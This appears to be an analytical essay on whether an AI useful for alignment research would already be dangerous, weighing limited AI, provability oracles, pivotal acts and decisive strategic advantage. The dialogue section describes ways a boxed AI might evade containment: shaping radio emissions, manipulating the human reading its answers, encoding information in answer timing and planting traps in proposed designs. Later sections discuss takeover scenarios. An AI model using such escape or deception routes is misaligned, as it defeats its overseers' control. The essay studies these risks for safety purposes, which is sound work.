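# Whether an AI able to do useful alignment research would already be dangerous

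## The question: can an AI be useful enough and still not dangerous?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model to misbehave in a particular way and see whether their tests catch it, or they look inside a model for patterns that accompany honest and dishonest answers. Other parts are closer to philosophy because nobody can yet run the relevant experiments. Many people in the field eventually aim to find out how to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, without losing control of it.

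A common plan is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason, which is that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, and the work may have to happen fast. Capable AI systems can help build still more capable ones. If they do this at machine speed while safety work depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, the humans will run out of time unless the problem is easy or developers hold back for a long while. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* presents the same reasoning in a short imagined dialogue. Bob fears that AI will speed up AI development too much for anyone to solve alignment in time, and Alice answers that the same AI could also speed up alignment work.

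In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Michael Dickens calls the plan an admission of defeat. He says the companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, do not expect to solve it themselves, and propose to use a method nobody has ever used. That objection would hold even if the AI doing the research were harmless. A more specific worry is that an AI good enough at research to help might already be good enough at other things to do enormous damage. Its developers would then need to have solved the alignment problem for that AI before they could safely ask it for help.

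### Limited AI

One possible answer is to use an AI too weak to do great harm. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls this "limited AI". A system might be narrow, able to help with alignment research but too ignorant of human psychology to manipulate anyone. It might be short-sighted, with aims that reach only a few hours ahead, or unambitious, with aims so easy to satisfy that defeating humanity would add nothing. Developers might also leave certain kinds of information out of its training. Karnofsky hopes that such systems could do a great deal of research on how to make less limited ones safe. He adds that they might do just as much research on making AI bigger and more capable, so developers would still have to choose to use them for safety.

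Among Karnofsky's examples, a short-sighted or unambitious system is safe because of its aims, so its developers have to be right about them. A narrow system is safe because of what it cannot do, even if its training has given it aims that nobody intended. This difference matters because nobody yet has a dependable way of checking an AI's aims. In the stricter sense, then, limited AI means a system that is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain abilities, knowledge or outputs, whatever its aims.

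### Two thresholds

The *usefulness threshold* is the lowest level of ability at which a system makes a material difference to alignment research. The *danger threshold* is the lowest level at which a system could cause a catastrophe if it tried, or if someone told it to.

Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 fully measured an AI system's ability. If systems became useful at 60 and dangerous at 80, any system from 60 up to just under 80 would be useful without being dangerous. If they became dangerous at 80 but useful only at 85, every useful system would already be dangerous.

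Even a gap of 20 points may be hard to use. If ability grows by five points a month, developers have four months to use it. If each new model is 25 points better than the last, they may go from 58 to 83 and never have a model in the range. They also need to know whether a model is in that range. *Bootstrapped Alignment* warns that several proposed methods for producing a helper AI might overshoot in capability, and that the people using them would probably not notice.

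How capable an AI must be to be useful also depends on what it is asked to do. Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, argues that no level of capability is both useful enough and safe. He considers an AI that outperforms top human experts in AI development, safety research and philosophy, and suggests that those abilities, together with the speed and ubiquity of current models, could be enough to take over the world. The example comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. In his reply, Greenblatt grants most of what Rogero says about it, but he thinks weaker systems can also help by adding a large amount of labour to human research without replacing it. Rogero answers that he does not expect meaningful progress on alignment from AIs that are not competent enough to be catastrophically dangerous.

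Part of this disagreement is about what alignment research is like. In the same discussion, Simon Lermen compares it to an excavation where nobody knows what lies underneath. If it is sand all the way down, every extra shovel helps, and even quite modest systems are useful enough. If there is bedrock below the sand, meaningful help requires something like genius, so an AI would have to be much more capable to be useful enough. Lermen thinks bedrock is more likely.

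### Many abilities

An AI's capability need not be treated as a single number. *The Problem*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence, predicts that weak AI systems will be subhuman in some domains and superhuman in others, in a strange mix. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that programs that beat people at chess are essentially useless for real-world tasks, and that the systems that mastered Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding are nowhere near generalising to anything else. These cases show that an AI can be highly skilled in one domain without being skilled in others. They are weaker evidence about research, which draws on many skills at once and has no fixed board or scoring rule.

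Usefulness and danger both depend on many abilities, so let a *profile* be a list of an AI's scores, one for each ability. Let *U* be the set of profiles sufficient for useful alignment research, *D* the set sufficient for catastrophe, and *B* the set that developers can build. A limited AI can be useful enough without being dangerous if at least one profile in *B* is in *U* but not in *D*, that is, if *B* ∩ *U* ⊈ *D*.

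Assume that gaining an ability never makes a system less useful or less dangerous. If capability is a single number, *U* and *D* are then both rays pointing upward, so one must contain the other, and the only question is which starts lower. With two or more abilities, neither set has to contain the other, a possibility that the single-number picture leaves out.

In an invented example, an AI is scored from 0 to 100 on three abilities: research (designing experiments on AI models and judging the results), persuasion (including deceiving people) and intrusion (breaking into computer systems and staying there unnoticed). Useful work requires a research score of at least 70. A catastrophe requires either an intrusion score of at least 80 and a persuasion score of at least 60, or a research score of at least 95 by itself, because a system that good at research could design a weapon or a much stronger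 successor.

| System | Research | Persuasion | Intrusion | In *U*? | In *D*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 75 | 40 | 50 | yes | no |
| Intruder | 50 | 70 | 85 | no | yes |
| Generalist | 75 | 65 | 82 | yes | yes |

Advocates of limited AI hope for the specialist, but building it may not be possible. Suppose training links the abilities so that persuasion and intrusion scores are never more than 10 points below the research score. Developers then couldn't build the specialist, because a system with a research score of 75 would have at least 65 in both persuasion and intrusion. They could still build a useful system outside *D*. The least dangerous system with a research score of 70 would have 60 in both persuasion and intrusion, and developers could raise research to 89 before intrusion had to reach 80. But if useful work required a research score of 90, every useful system they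 could build would have at least 80 in both persuasion and intrusion, and none would be outside *D*.

The danger was the same in those last two cases. A moderate tie between abilities rules out an AI that is useful enough and still not dangerous only if alignment research also demands a lot of ability. Demanding research isn't enough on its own either, unless research ability at 95 is dangerous by itself. Anyone arguing that no limited AI can help therefore has to show both how closely the abilities are tied and how much ability the research demands.

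### Two directions of overlap

People who say that useful and dangerous abilities go together may mean either of two things, neither of which implies the other. They may mean that any AI able to cause a catastrophe could also do the research (*D* ⊆ *U*), or that any AI able to do the research could also cause a catastrophe (*U* ⊆ *D*).

Carlsmith thinks that AI systems capable of causing a loss of control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. One reason he gives is that AIs that had broken free of human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem themselves, presumably so that the more powerful systems they built did not turn against them. He concludes that for at least some period before any loss of control, someone will probably have had an AI capable of serving as an "alignment MVP", one that safely does alignment research at least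 as well as top human experts.

The reason only partly supports the conclusion. "Eventually" allows for an AI that takes control first and becomes good at alignment research later, or that never becomes good at it and suffers as a result. Carlsmith himself remarks that a failure of that kind would leave humans no better off. His claim is also about loss of control, and there are other kinds of catastrophe. A criminal group might do immense harm with the intruder in the table, even if it were no use to a safety team.

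If Carlsmith is right, though, the news for the plan is fairly good, because AI systems become useful no later than they become dangerous as they improve. But he does not show, or claim to show, that they become useful before they become dangerous. *D* ⊆ *U* also holds if the two sets are identical, in which case the first useful system is also the first dangerous one.

Only the claim that usefulness brings danger threatens limited AI, and Rogero makes this claim. A weaker version would be as serious a problem for the plan: a mind could in principle be brilliant at alignment research and hopeless at everything harmful, but no known training method produces one. The plan needs a profile in *B* that developers can actually produce.

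### Capability, disposition and access

An AI can be dangerous in its *capability* (what it can do), its *disposition* (what it tends to do), or its *access* (what it is connected to and permitted to do). A biologist who knows how to culture a lethal virus but has no wish to and no laboratory is dangerous only in capability. An AI acting on its own would need the capability, disposition, and access to cause a catastrophe. If a person ordered it to cause one, it would still need the capability and access, but the only disposition it would need is to obey.

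The exchange over Rogero's essay moves between these senses. Rogero begins with capability, but much of his argument is about disposition. He argues that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would also be clever enough to notice that its goals differ from those of its makers, and to wonder why it should help them. Greenblatt asks why the goals must differ. Rogero replies that the premise already implies that they do, because developers who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need its help with alignment. Greenblatt disagrees, arguing that humans might have no hope of aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly but still manage to align one that is only just good enough to take over the research.

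Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, focuses on what access the AIs have. He is willing to assume that they know they are misaligned, and he still thinks people can get useful work out of them. Greenblatt's concession about the expert-level system also depends on access. He says the system could probably take over the world without becoming more capable if people deployed it widely, without strong countermeasures, and allowed several years of industrial expansion.

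The danger threshold is a level of capability, but where it lies depends on how much access the AI has. An AI that can only write to one screen in a locked room needs far more skill to cause a catastrophe than an AI that runs a company's servers. Reducing access therefore shrinks *D*, but it also shrinks *U*, because an AI that cannot run experiments is less useful for research. With the most access, Greenblatt observes, an AI to which people had handed over all safety work would be able to take over "almost by definition". The number of AIs matters too. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that developers combine many limited AIs into a team, but warns that the team may be more dangerous than any of its members.

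Carlsmith calls it a "sweet spot" when people get a lot of good safety work from AI systems that cannot do catastrophic harm, and he allows that people may achieve this by closing off the AIs' harmful options. Such a sweet spot could exist even if every useful AI had dangerous capabilities. The hope for limited AI is more demanding, because it requires the AI's own lack of ability to prevent the harm.

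### Kosoy's argument that a range exists

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, argues that there must be some gap between the ability an AI needs to be useful enough and the ability that makes it dangerous. She made the argument in the comments on the first of a series of dialogues, held in late 2021, between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading pessimist about alignment. Yudkowsky holds that survival requires a pivotal act, a single AI-enabled action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Kosoy points out that she and Yudkowsky seem to agree that it is productive for human researchers to work on alignment, but not to attempt a pivotal act directly. She infers that some range of AI ability allows superhuman alignment research but not pivotal acts. She adds that the range may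 be so narrow that AI development crosses it very quickly.

This is quite a strong argument about pivotal acts. Human researchers are good enough for the research but not for the act, and if ability can increase in small steps, the same should be true of something slightly better than them. However, the argument doesn't show that such an AI would be below the danger threshold. Wrecking the world may well be easier than protecting it. Kosoy makes a similar point in the same comment: safety measures tend to reduce capability, so an AI strong enough to pose a risk is not necessarily strong enough to perform a pivotal act for anyone's benefit. Some or all of her range might therefore lie inside *D*. Scale also weakens the human example. The owner of an AI with the abilities of one good researcher can run thousands of copies, faster than any person works, and abilities that are harmless in a single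 human may not be harmless at that scale.

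## Whether an AI limited enough to be safe can help enough

Kosoy starts from human researchers and asks what something slightly better could do. Yudkowsky instead starts from an extremely capable AI and takes away its means of doing harm, one at a time, until it seems safe. He does this in an imagined conversation between Alice, who proposes the restrictions, and Bob, who looks for ways around them. They end up with a *provability oracle*, an AI whose only output is whether a given theorem has a machine-checked proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe but complains that it is useless.

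### From answering questions to checking proofs

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions, which people in the field call an oracle. They call an AI that acts in the world by itself a genie. Bob points out that "only answer questions" is itself a goal that is hard to define precisely, and that developers who get it wrong may end up with an AI that pursues a different goal. He also questions how much an oracle could help. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) might protect the world from other AIs, at least for a while. An oracle couldn't, unless somebody asked it how to build the genie, and then the restriction would have achieved nothing.

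Bob's comparison can be written as the product *pv*, where *p* is the probability that developers build a system without a disaster and *v* is the probability that the system, once safely built, gets the world out of danger. A restriction raises *p* and lowers *v*, so it is worth having only if it raises *pv*. Suppose a genie has *p* = 10% and *v* = 80%, so *pv* is 8%, while an oracle has *p* = 12% and *v* = 20%, so *pv* is only 2.4%. Even a system that developers were 95% sure to build safely would need *v* above 8.4% to do better than the genie. This calculation assumes that one system has to do the whole job, which several of Yudkowsky's critics deny.

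Alice next puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob doubts that people can foresee every strategy open to something much smarter than they are. For instance, the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the AI's circuits, and the AI might learn to shape them. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate the person who reads the answers. Alice decides not to tell it about humans, and Bob replies that it may be able to deduce a lot by looking at its own code. By this stage the restrictions also make the AI less useful, because an AI that has never heard of people can't help with any question about them.

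Alice then limits the answer to a few bits. Bob notices that the AI could smuggle out information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time too. It is hard to think of a question worth asking with so little output, but Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Because nobody can check the answer, an AI with the wrong goals could choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI later on, so even one bit can do great harm if people stake the future on it.

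Alice's last proposal removes the need for trust. People choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI produces a proof in which every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A simple program checks the steps and outputs 1 if all are valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker, and no human ever reads the proof.

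If the checker works, a 1 reliably means that the theorem has been proved, even if the AI is dishonest, because the AI cannot make an invalid step valid. It can only withhold a proof. A 0 is therefore weak evidence, because the theorem may be false or too hard for the AI to prove, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it.

Bob accepts that the complete system might work, and asks what it would be used for. Alice suggests settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and says the oracle could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob answers from experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was trying to work out mathematically how a safe AI should reason. Most of the work there was thinking up theorems, and the researchers rarely had an exact theorem without knowing whether it was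 true. Bob says that if they had owned the oracle from the beginning, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month.

Alice then wants the AI to suggest theorems as well, and Bob thinks this brings the danger back. Suppose the AI outlines a design for an AI that can build successors it has reason to trust, and proves something about the design. Even a flawless proof would show only that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, and people would still have to judge whether those definitions describe an AI they want. Bob worries that the design would contain a known kind of trap, such as a vulnerability to blackmail or a decision rule that lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs outweigh everything else. An AI that picks the theorems can tell its readers a great deal and has many ways to influence how they build later AIs.

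The estimate of a week or a month comes from one institute and covers only its own work, which is unusually abstract. The oracle might be even less useful for experimental alignment research, since whether a test catches a deceptive model can't be stated as a theorem of set theory. It could be worth a great deal to a team trying to prove that a piece of security software is correct. Its usefulness depends on whether people can already state exactly what they want to know. Alice's final device is safe because people do this before the AI gets involved, but in much research, working out the exact question is most of the work.

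### A limited AI that matters

Yudkowsky treats the dialogue as an instance of the open problem of finding a *relevant limited AI*, one constrained in ways that make it much safer but still able to do something useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. A solution has to describe a task, show that doing it correctly would make great progress, and show that a limited AI could do it. The provability oracle may be limited enough, but when he wrote, nobody had a plan for saving the world with a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. Agreeing to build only provability oracles would not help either, in his view, because humanity is not coordinated enough to keep to that indefinitely, and the oracles would not stop anyone from building other kinds of AI.

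Being relevant in Yudkowsky's sense requires much more than materially helping alignment research. An AI could save a safety team years of work and still not be relevant in this sense if another company built a lethal AI.

MIRI recommended making a system as reliable as possible and also giving it the bare minimum of capabilities, because every extra capability is one more thing to align and one more point of failure. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrects readers who thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as an alternative to a reliable one. In the comments, someone asks about a system with a known flaw that its developers run only at a scale where they expect it to behave well. The reply is that a project relying heavily on this is probably in a really bad state, and that it would be better to have a system that never searches for solutions to problems people don't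 want solved than one that searches and fails because it lacks the hardware. On this view, safety should come from what the system is disposed to do rather than from what it is unable to do, which gives up the main attraction of limited AI.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks there are no weak pivotal acts

A *weak pivotal act* would be a pivotal act that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. In a long list of reasons for expecting disaster, published in 2022, Yudkowsky says that there are none. His argument has roughly five steps:

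1. Soon after one group can build an AI able to destroy the world, other groups will be able to do so too. He suggests five more within two years.
2. Sooner or later one of them will run such an AI unsafely. If the leading groups hold back, they only delay this.
3. Somebody therefore has to use an early AI to stop all the others.
4. Humans can't do this unaided, or they could do it now.
5. An AI that can do it is powerful enough to be deadly if its aims are wrong.

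His standard example of a sufficiently powerful act is using self-replicating nanomachines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses it to indicate how much power is needed, not to recommend it, and says it is only a mild overestimate. His example at the other extreme is a sponge, which is perfectly safe but prevents nothing.

In a group chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI that works under close supervision. An anonymous participant proposed using AI only on well-specified problems, where the people giving feedback understand why an action is good before they approve it. Yudkowsky agreed that many AIs are too weak to fool anyone, such as ones that generate cat pictures, but said that nothing anyone could do with such an AI would save the world. He said an AI that designed complete nanosystems could, but people couldn't check its designs,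 because no human can reliably work out the consequences of a DNA sequence by inspecting it.

The step from 4 to 5 needs more support than it gets. Humans may be unable to do something because nobody knows how, or because there are too few people and they work too slowly. A million tireless programmers could do things that humanity can't do now, even if none of them were a genius. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of Yudkowsky's list by a writer who goes by lc, gives an example from computer security. Lc says that current models are much better than lc at security research, since they can read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. Their advantage came largely from speed and stamina, and as of about April 2026 they did basically nothing that lc couldn't have understood if they had described each step.

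That is a counterexample to the idea that a useful system must work in ways people cannot follow, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. A model that finds security holes overnight can also exploit them. One commenter objects that being able to follow an AI's reasoning is much less reassuring when the AI is choosing its actions to get around you.

Yudkowsky also points out that nobody has named a weak pivotal act, although people have looked. This is some evidence, but they were mostly looking for one act, by one project, that would work within a year or two. That time limit is open to doubt. Lc argues that serious governments could prevent the development of dangerous AI for more than two years, because training the most advanced models has become enormously expensive and depends on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter replies that this would only postpone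 the deadline, since someone in a small country with enough chips would eventually develop dangerous AI. But if governments can delay it by ten years, an AI that speeds up research during that time might be enough, without carrying out a pivotal act.

### Many actors instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) accepts that no weak pivotal act exists. He argues that if it is so unsafe for a single actor to force the whole world onto a new path, single actors shouldn't plan to do it. A laboratory that intended to burn everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into trying to act first, and it would have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders. Critch prefers a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change.

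Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. Critch thinks the pivotal process is safer and more practical, though he does not claim it will succeed.

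Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the internet's software to make it secure enough, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that people can already build effectively unhackable systems by using unchangeable code, several computers that check one another, and very few outside connections. A third pointed out that a system for detecting rogue AI would have to take in huge amounts of information, process it in complicated ways, and be updated often, so it couldn't be built like that and would probably be hackable.

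That exchange divides a pivotal outcome into parts with different requirements. Fixed-purpose secure systems may need no advanced AI, while software that can recognise a rogue AI might need a very capable one. Getting the consent of every major country is a political problem, and even a brilliant limited AI might not help much with it. Spreading the work over many actors makes the whole effort less threatening and may let weaker AIs do some of it, but it doesn't make the hardest part any easier.

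### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, rejects the demand to name a single act by which AI will save the world. He thinks this is a bit like asking someone in 1800 for a simple story about how the world of 2000 works. He wants AI to do many different things, including running factories, writing software and managing militaries about as well as unaligned AI could, so that humans can hold their own against a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely. He also wants it to help with alignment research and with designing and enforcing agreements between laboratories.

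Much of Christiano's list doesn't support the case for limited AI. An AI that could manage a military as well as an unaligned one is not weak, and Christiano is relying on people being able to align it. But he separately claims that many kinds of limited system could greatly accelerate research and development, and he thinks Yudkowsky's claims about what particular kinds of system can't do are poorly supported. If Christiano is right, a system can be useful enough by doing part of a large job.

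One objection is that AI that speeds up safety research would also speed up research into dangerous AI. Christiano says that future AI could automate both his job and the jobs of people who work on making AI more capable. Suppose that, at the present speed of research, making powerful AI safe would take 20 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, the safety research takes 4 years and dangerous AI arrives in 2. If AI makes safety research five times as fast but the other research only twice as fast, the safety research takes 4 years and dangerous AI arrives in 5. Speeding up both equally does not change which comes first, and it leaves less time for anything that does not speed up, such as legislation.

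Christiano doesn't think AI has to be more useful for alignment than for anything else. He considers it reasonable to aim for aligned AI that accelerates good things at the same rate as dangerous technology, and he measures the time available by how much thinking and acting gets done rather than by the calendar. This position is consistent for someone who expects safety work to keep pace anyway, but anyone who thinks safety work is already behind needs AI to speed it up more than it speeds up dangerous technology.

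A participant in the discussion also objected that having aligned AIs as strong as the unaligned ones isn't enough if attackers have the advantage, because it may take only one successful attack. Another suggested that the dispute depends on how suddenly an AI can become powerful. If one system could quickly gain enormous power over the rest of the world, whether by improving itself or by seizing computers, then having aligned AIs that were competitive in several industries wouldn't protect anybody. Christiano expects the world to be full of AIs slightly less powerful than the newest one, which would make such a takeover much harder. The case for many modest contributions is much weaker if an AI or its owner could gain a decisive advantage.

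### How the goal sets the usefulness threshold

People who disagree about whether limited AI can be useful enough often have different uses in mind. Lc complains that talk of pivotal acts makes readers overestimate how powerful an AI must be to contribute. Lc lists contributions such as advancing interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), showing legislators clearly what the risks are, and making it harder for a slightly smarter misaligned AI to gather power. Each requires different skills, and the requirements also depend on the state of the world. For example, persuading a government that already has doubts takes less skill than persuading one that has none.

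Alignment research varies widely in difficulty. In his first dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposes a pivotal act in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky answers that this sounds more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, because an AI that solved alignment for people would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. He would prefer an AI that could avoid both subjects. If he could get any pivotal act at all, he would choose one that needed less alignment.

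Kosoy ranks the two tasks in the opposite order, since humans can already do the research but not the act. The two views are compatible if she means contributing to the research and Yudkowsky means finishing it. A system might be able to suggest an experiment long before it could produce a complete solution that people could rely on. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't rule out a limited AI that contributes to a larger human effort. He would say that the contribution won't be enough in the time available, which depends on how hard alignment is and how fast competitors are moving, as well as on what the AI can do.

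Yudkowsky accepts that an AI's abilities could be very uneven. In the 2021 chat he said that, in principle, an AI could be a superintelligent engineer of proteins and nanosystems but worse than a human at psychological manipulation, because its makers had asked it not to think much about that subject. Such an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He believes that the abilities people need for a pivotal act are themselves lethal.

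### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is probably the best place to look for an AI that is both brilliant and safe, because a computer can check the results and the AI needs no contact with the world to produce them. In the dialogue, Ngo asks whether Yudkowsky's understanding of intelligence rules out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replies that it rules out very little. He says that if proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, were enough for some pivotal act, it would immediately become the obvious line of research, although he wouldn't know how to build the prover safely.

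Yudkowsky then imagines that a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture would save the world at once, because aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange. The conjecture relates the prime factors of two whole numbers to those of their sum. He thinks people could plausibly train a "shallow mind" to find the proof, though he isn't sure this would work. By practising against itself, the AI would memorise a vast number of fairly simple patterns of argument, and it would make up for its lack of deep understanding with a huge memory and a very long search. Ngo has in mind a more ambitious AI, which would understand mathematics more deeply than any human but perhaps understand nothing else. Yudkowsky doubts that mathematical ability separates so cleanly from other abilities, and he denies that helping to solve alignment is much like finding a proof of the ABC conjecture without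 thinking too deeply about it.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, was more sceptical about narrow mathematical AI. He named theorem proving and computer programming as two of the few things AI still couldn't do well, and said that good versions of both were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything humans can). If he was right, people would have an excellent theorem prover for almost no time before more dangerous AI arrived.

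AI systems have since become very good at mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Together they solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. It had learned by attempting millions of formal problems and having a proof checker mark its attempts. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

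A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a version of a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The models kept to the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so human graders had to judge them. Olympiad problems have known solutions that talented teenagers can find in a few hours, so the results are weaker evidence about research mathematics.

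An optimist can take this as support for Ngo, because AI reached a gold-medal standard in mathematics without causing a catastrophe. Unless those systems already count as full AGI, good theorem proving has turned out to be further from full AGI than Soares thought. Yudkowsky's shallow mind, which he called only plausible, also looks more realistic now, since AlphaProof learned in much the way he described.

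The record can also be read in Soares's favour. The specialist systems of 2024 did worse at mathematics than the general-purpose models of 2025, and models of that kind also write software, the other ability on his list. The gold-medal scores don't show that people can build an AI that is superb at mathematics and poor at everything dangerous.

To settle the matter, somebody would have to train a model almost exclusively on mathematics and see how far it got. In the comments on lc's review, lc asks why companies spend billions on training tasks for separate skills if progress in one carries over so readily to the others. If it did, companies could train on mathematics, where practice problems are cheap to produce, and their models would also become good at law and programming. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guesses that a company that trained on mathematics alone would soon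 stop making progress even at mathematics, because the model would overfit to a narrow set of tasks. If he is right, the best AI mathematician that people know how to build will always be a generalist. Neither had figures from inside the companies, which have presumably measured this.

How general the AI is may not matter for Alice's purposes, because her restrictions apply to what it can send out. Developers could take a general-purpose model, isolate it, and let out only the verdict of a proof checker. Something close to a provability oracle is now a practical possibility, and the interesting question is again what to ask it.

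### What provers can do for safety

In 2021, in the same group chat as Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro answered by proposing that people never deploy an AI system without a proof that its behaviour will stay within certain limits. The limits would be very conservative at first and be relaxed later, and eventually computers would run AI software only after checking its proof. He noted that checking proofs takes little computation. Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, had about 38,000 theorems, and a 500-line program could check all of them quickly. Finding proofs was harder, but an early AI prover could already prove 56% of the library's theorems, and he expected similar systems to improve soon.

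Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would say. A modern AI is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody knows how to read. People can prove how large the rounding errors in its calculations will be, but he isn't worried about rounding errors. Omohundro replied that the proofs should be about behaviour. To guarantee that a robot butler never leaves the house, for example, engineers would write a formal description of the house, the robot's position and the program that controls it. Yudkowsky still saw a gap between what people can prove and what they want to be true. Another participant added that a program running correctly may have far-reaching effects that its specification doesn't cover. Omohundro was not sure how to put such limits on an AI's use of language.

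AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as Omohundro expected, and can now find ones that were out of reach in 2021. That doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because someone still has to tell a better prover what to prove. Bob had the same complaint about the oracle.

The prover is most useful where people already know what they want to prove. Omohundro mentions cryptographic systems and compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run), for which engineers have written exact specifications and proved that the software meets them. These proofs take a lot of skilled labour. If the prover greatly reduced that labour, engineers could verify many more programs, including the ones that isolate an AI from the internet or control which files it can change. This would be part of what Critch's more secure internet requires. It would also raise the danger threshold for other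 AIs, since they would need more skill to break through verified software than ordinary software.

A limited AI could therefore help even if it had no ideas about alignment, by making it safer to use more capable systems that do. But the benefit would depend on the weakest part of the arrangement. A proof about software doesn't cover a flaw in the hardware or an employee whom a more capable system persuades to copy a file.

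How much the prover may output also matters. If engineers write both the program and the specification, the AI can just report whether a proof exists, as in Alice's last design. It is much more useful if it also writes the program, but then people have to run code from a system they don't trust. The proof rules out what the specification forbids and nothing else. A mail server might be proven never to reveal a password and still be written to delay certain messages, because nobody thought to forbid that. People could ask the AI to write a better specification, but then it would be choosing the theorems, the freedom Bob refused to give it.

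## Whether an AI that invents across fields would give a decisive advantage

Alice and Bob worried about an AI that gets something harmful past the people who read its output. An AI could also be dangerous because of what it invents, even while doing exactly what its owner asks. Christiano's hope for many modest contributions depends on nobody getting so far ahead that everyone else's contributions stop mattering. A system that made discoveries in many fields might put its owner, or itself, that far ahead.

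### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. KatjaGrace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, that the gap between one project's abilities and everyone else's has to be big enough for the project to gain this advantage.

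Most leads fall far short of a decisive advantage. A company with a commercial lead has the best product and perhaps enormous profits, but it still has to obey the law, and it has no army. A first-mover advantage, such as patents or loyal customers, comes from arriving early, but latecomers often overcome it. A country with a military edge can win battles or deter attacks, but its enemies can usually still hurt it badly.

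It is hard to judge whether the atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage. In the discussion under the summary, one participant suggests that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to send its army across the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace adds that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, so even a successful attack would be little evidence of what a small group could do.

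The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better example of a small group winning. A few hundred men under Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, and a few hundred under Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire. Epidemics helped them, and local rebels joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the same discussion, doesn't think the rebels weaken the comparison, because an AI could find allies too. He imagines a world war between human factions in which an AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. The epidemics weaken the comparison more, since nobody planned them.

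Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopaedia entry on the concept, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would never have had a decisive advantage. An AI can therefore be dangerous with much less capability than it would need to give someone such an advantage, and a successful objection to the argument below would rule out only one of the ways a research AI might be dangerous.

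### Who would hold it

The advantage would belong to the AI if it pursued its own aims and people could no longer control it, and to whoever gives the orders if it did as it was told. That may be a very small group, because, as KatjaGrace observes, the people who work on a project are often not the people who control it. Thousands of engineers might build an AI that obeys a handful of directors, or a government that has taken over the company. Making the AI obedient would protect people from the AI itself, but whoever controls it could still use it against them.

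If different people control different copies of an AI program, the copies could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. KatjaGrace says control of a new technology is usually divided like this, because its makers tend to sell it.

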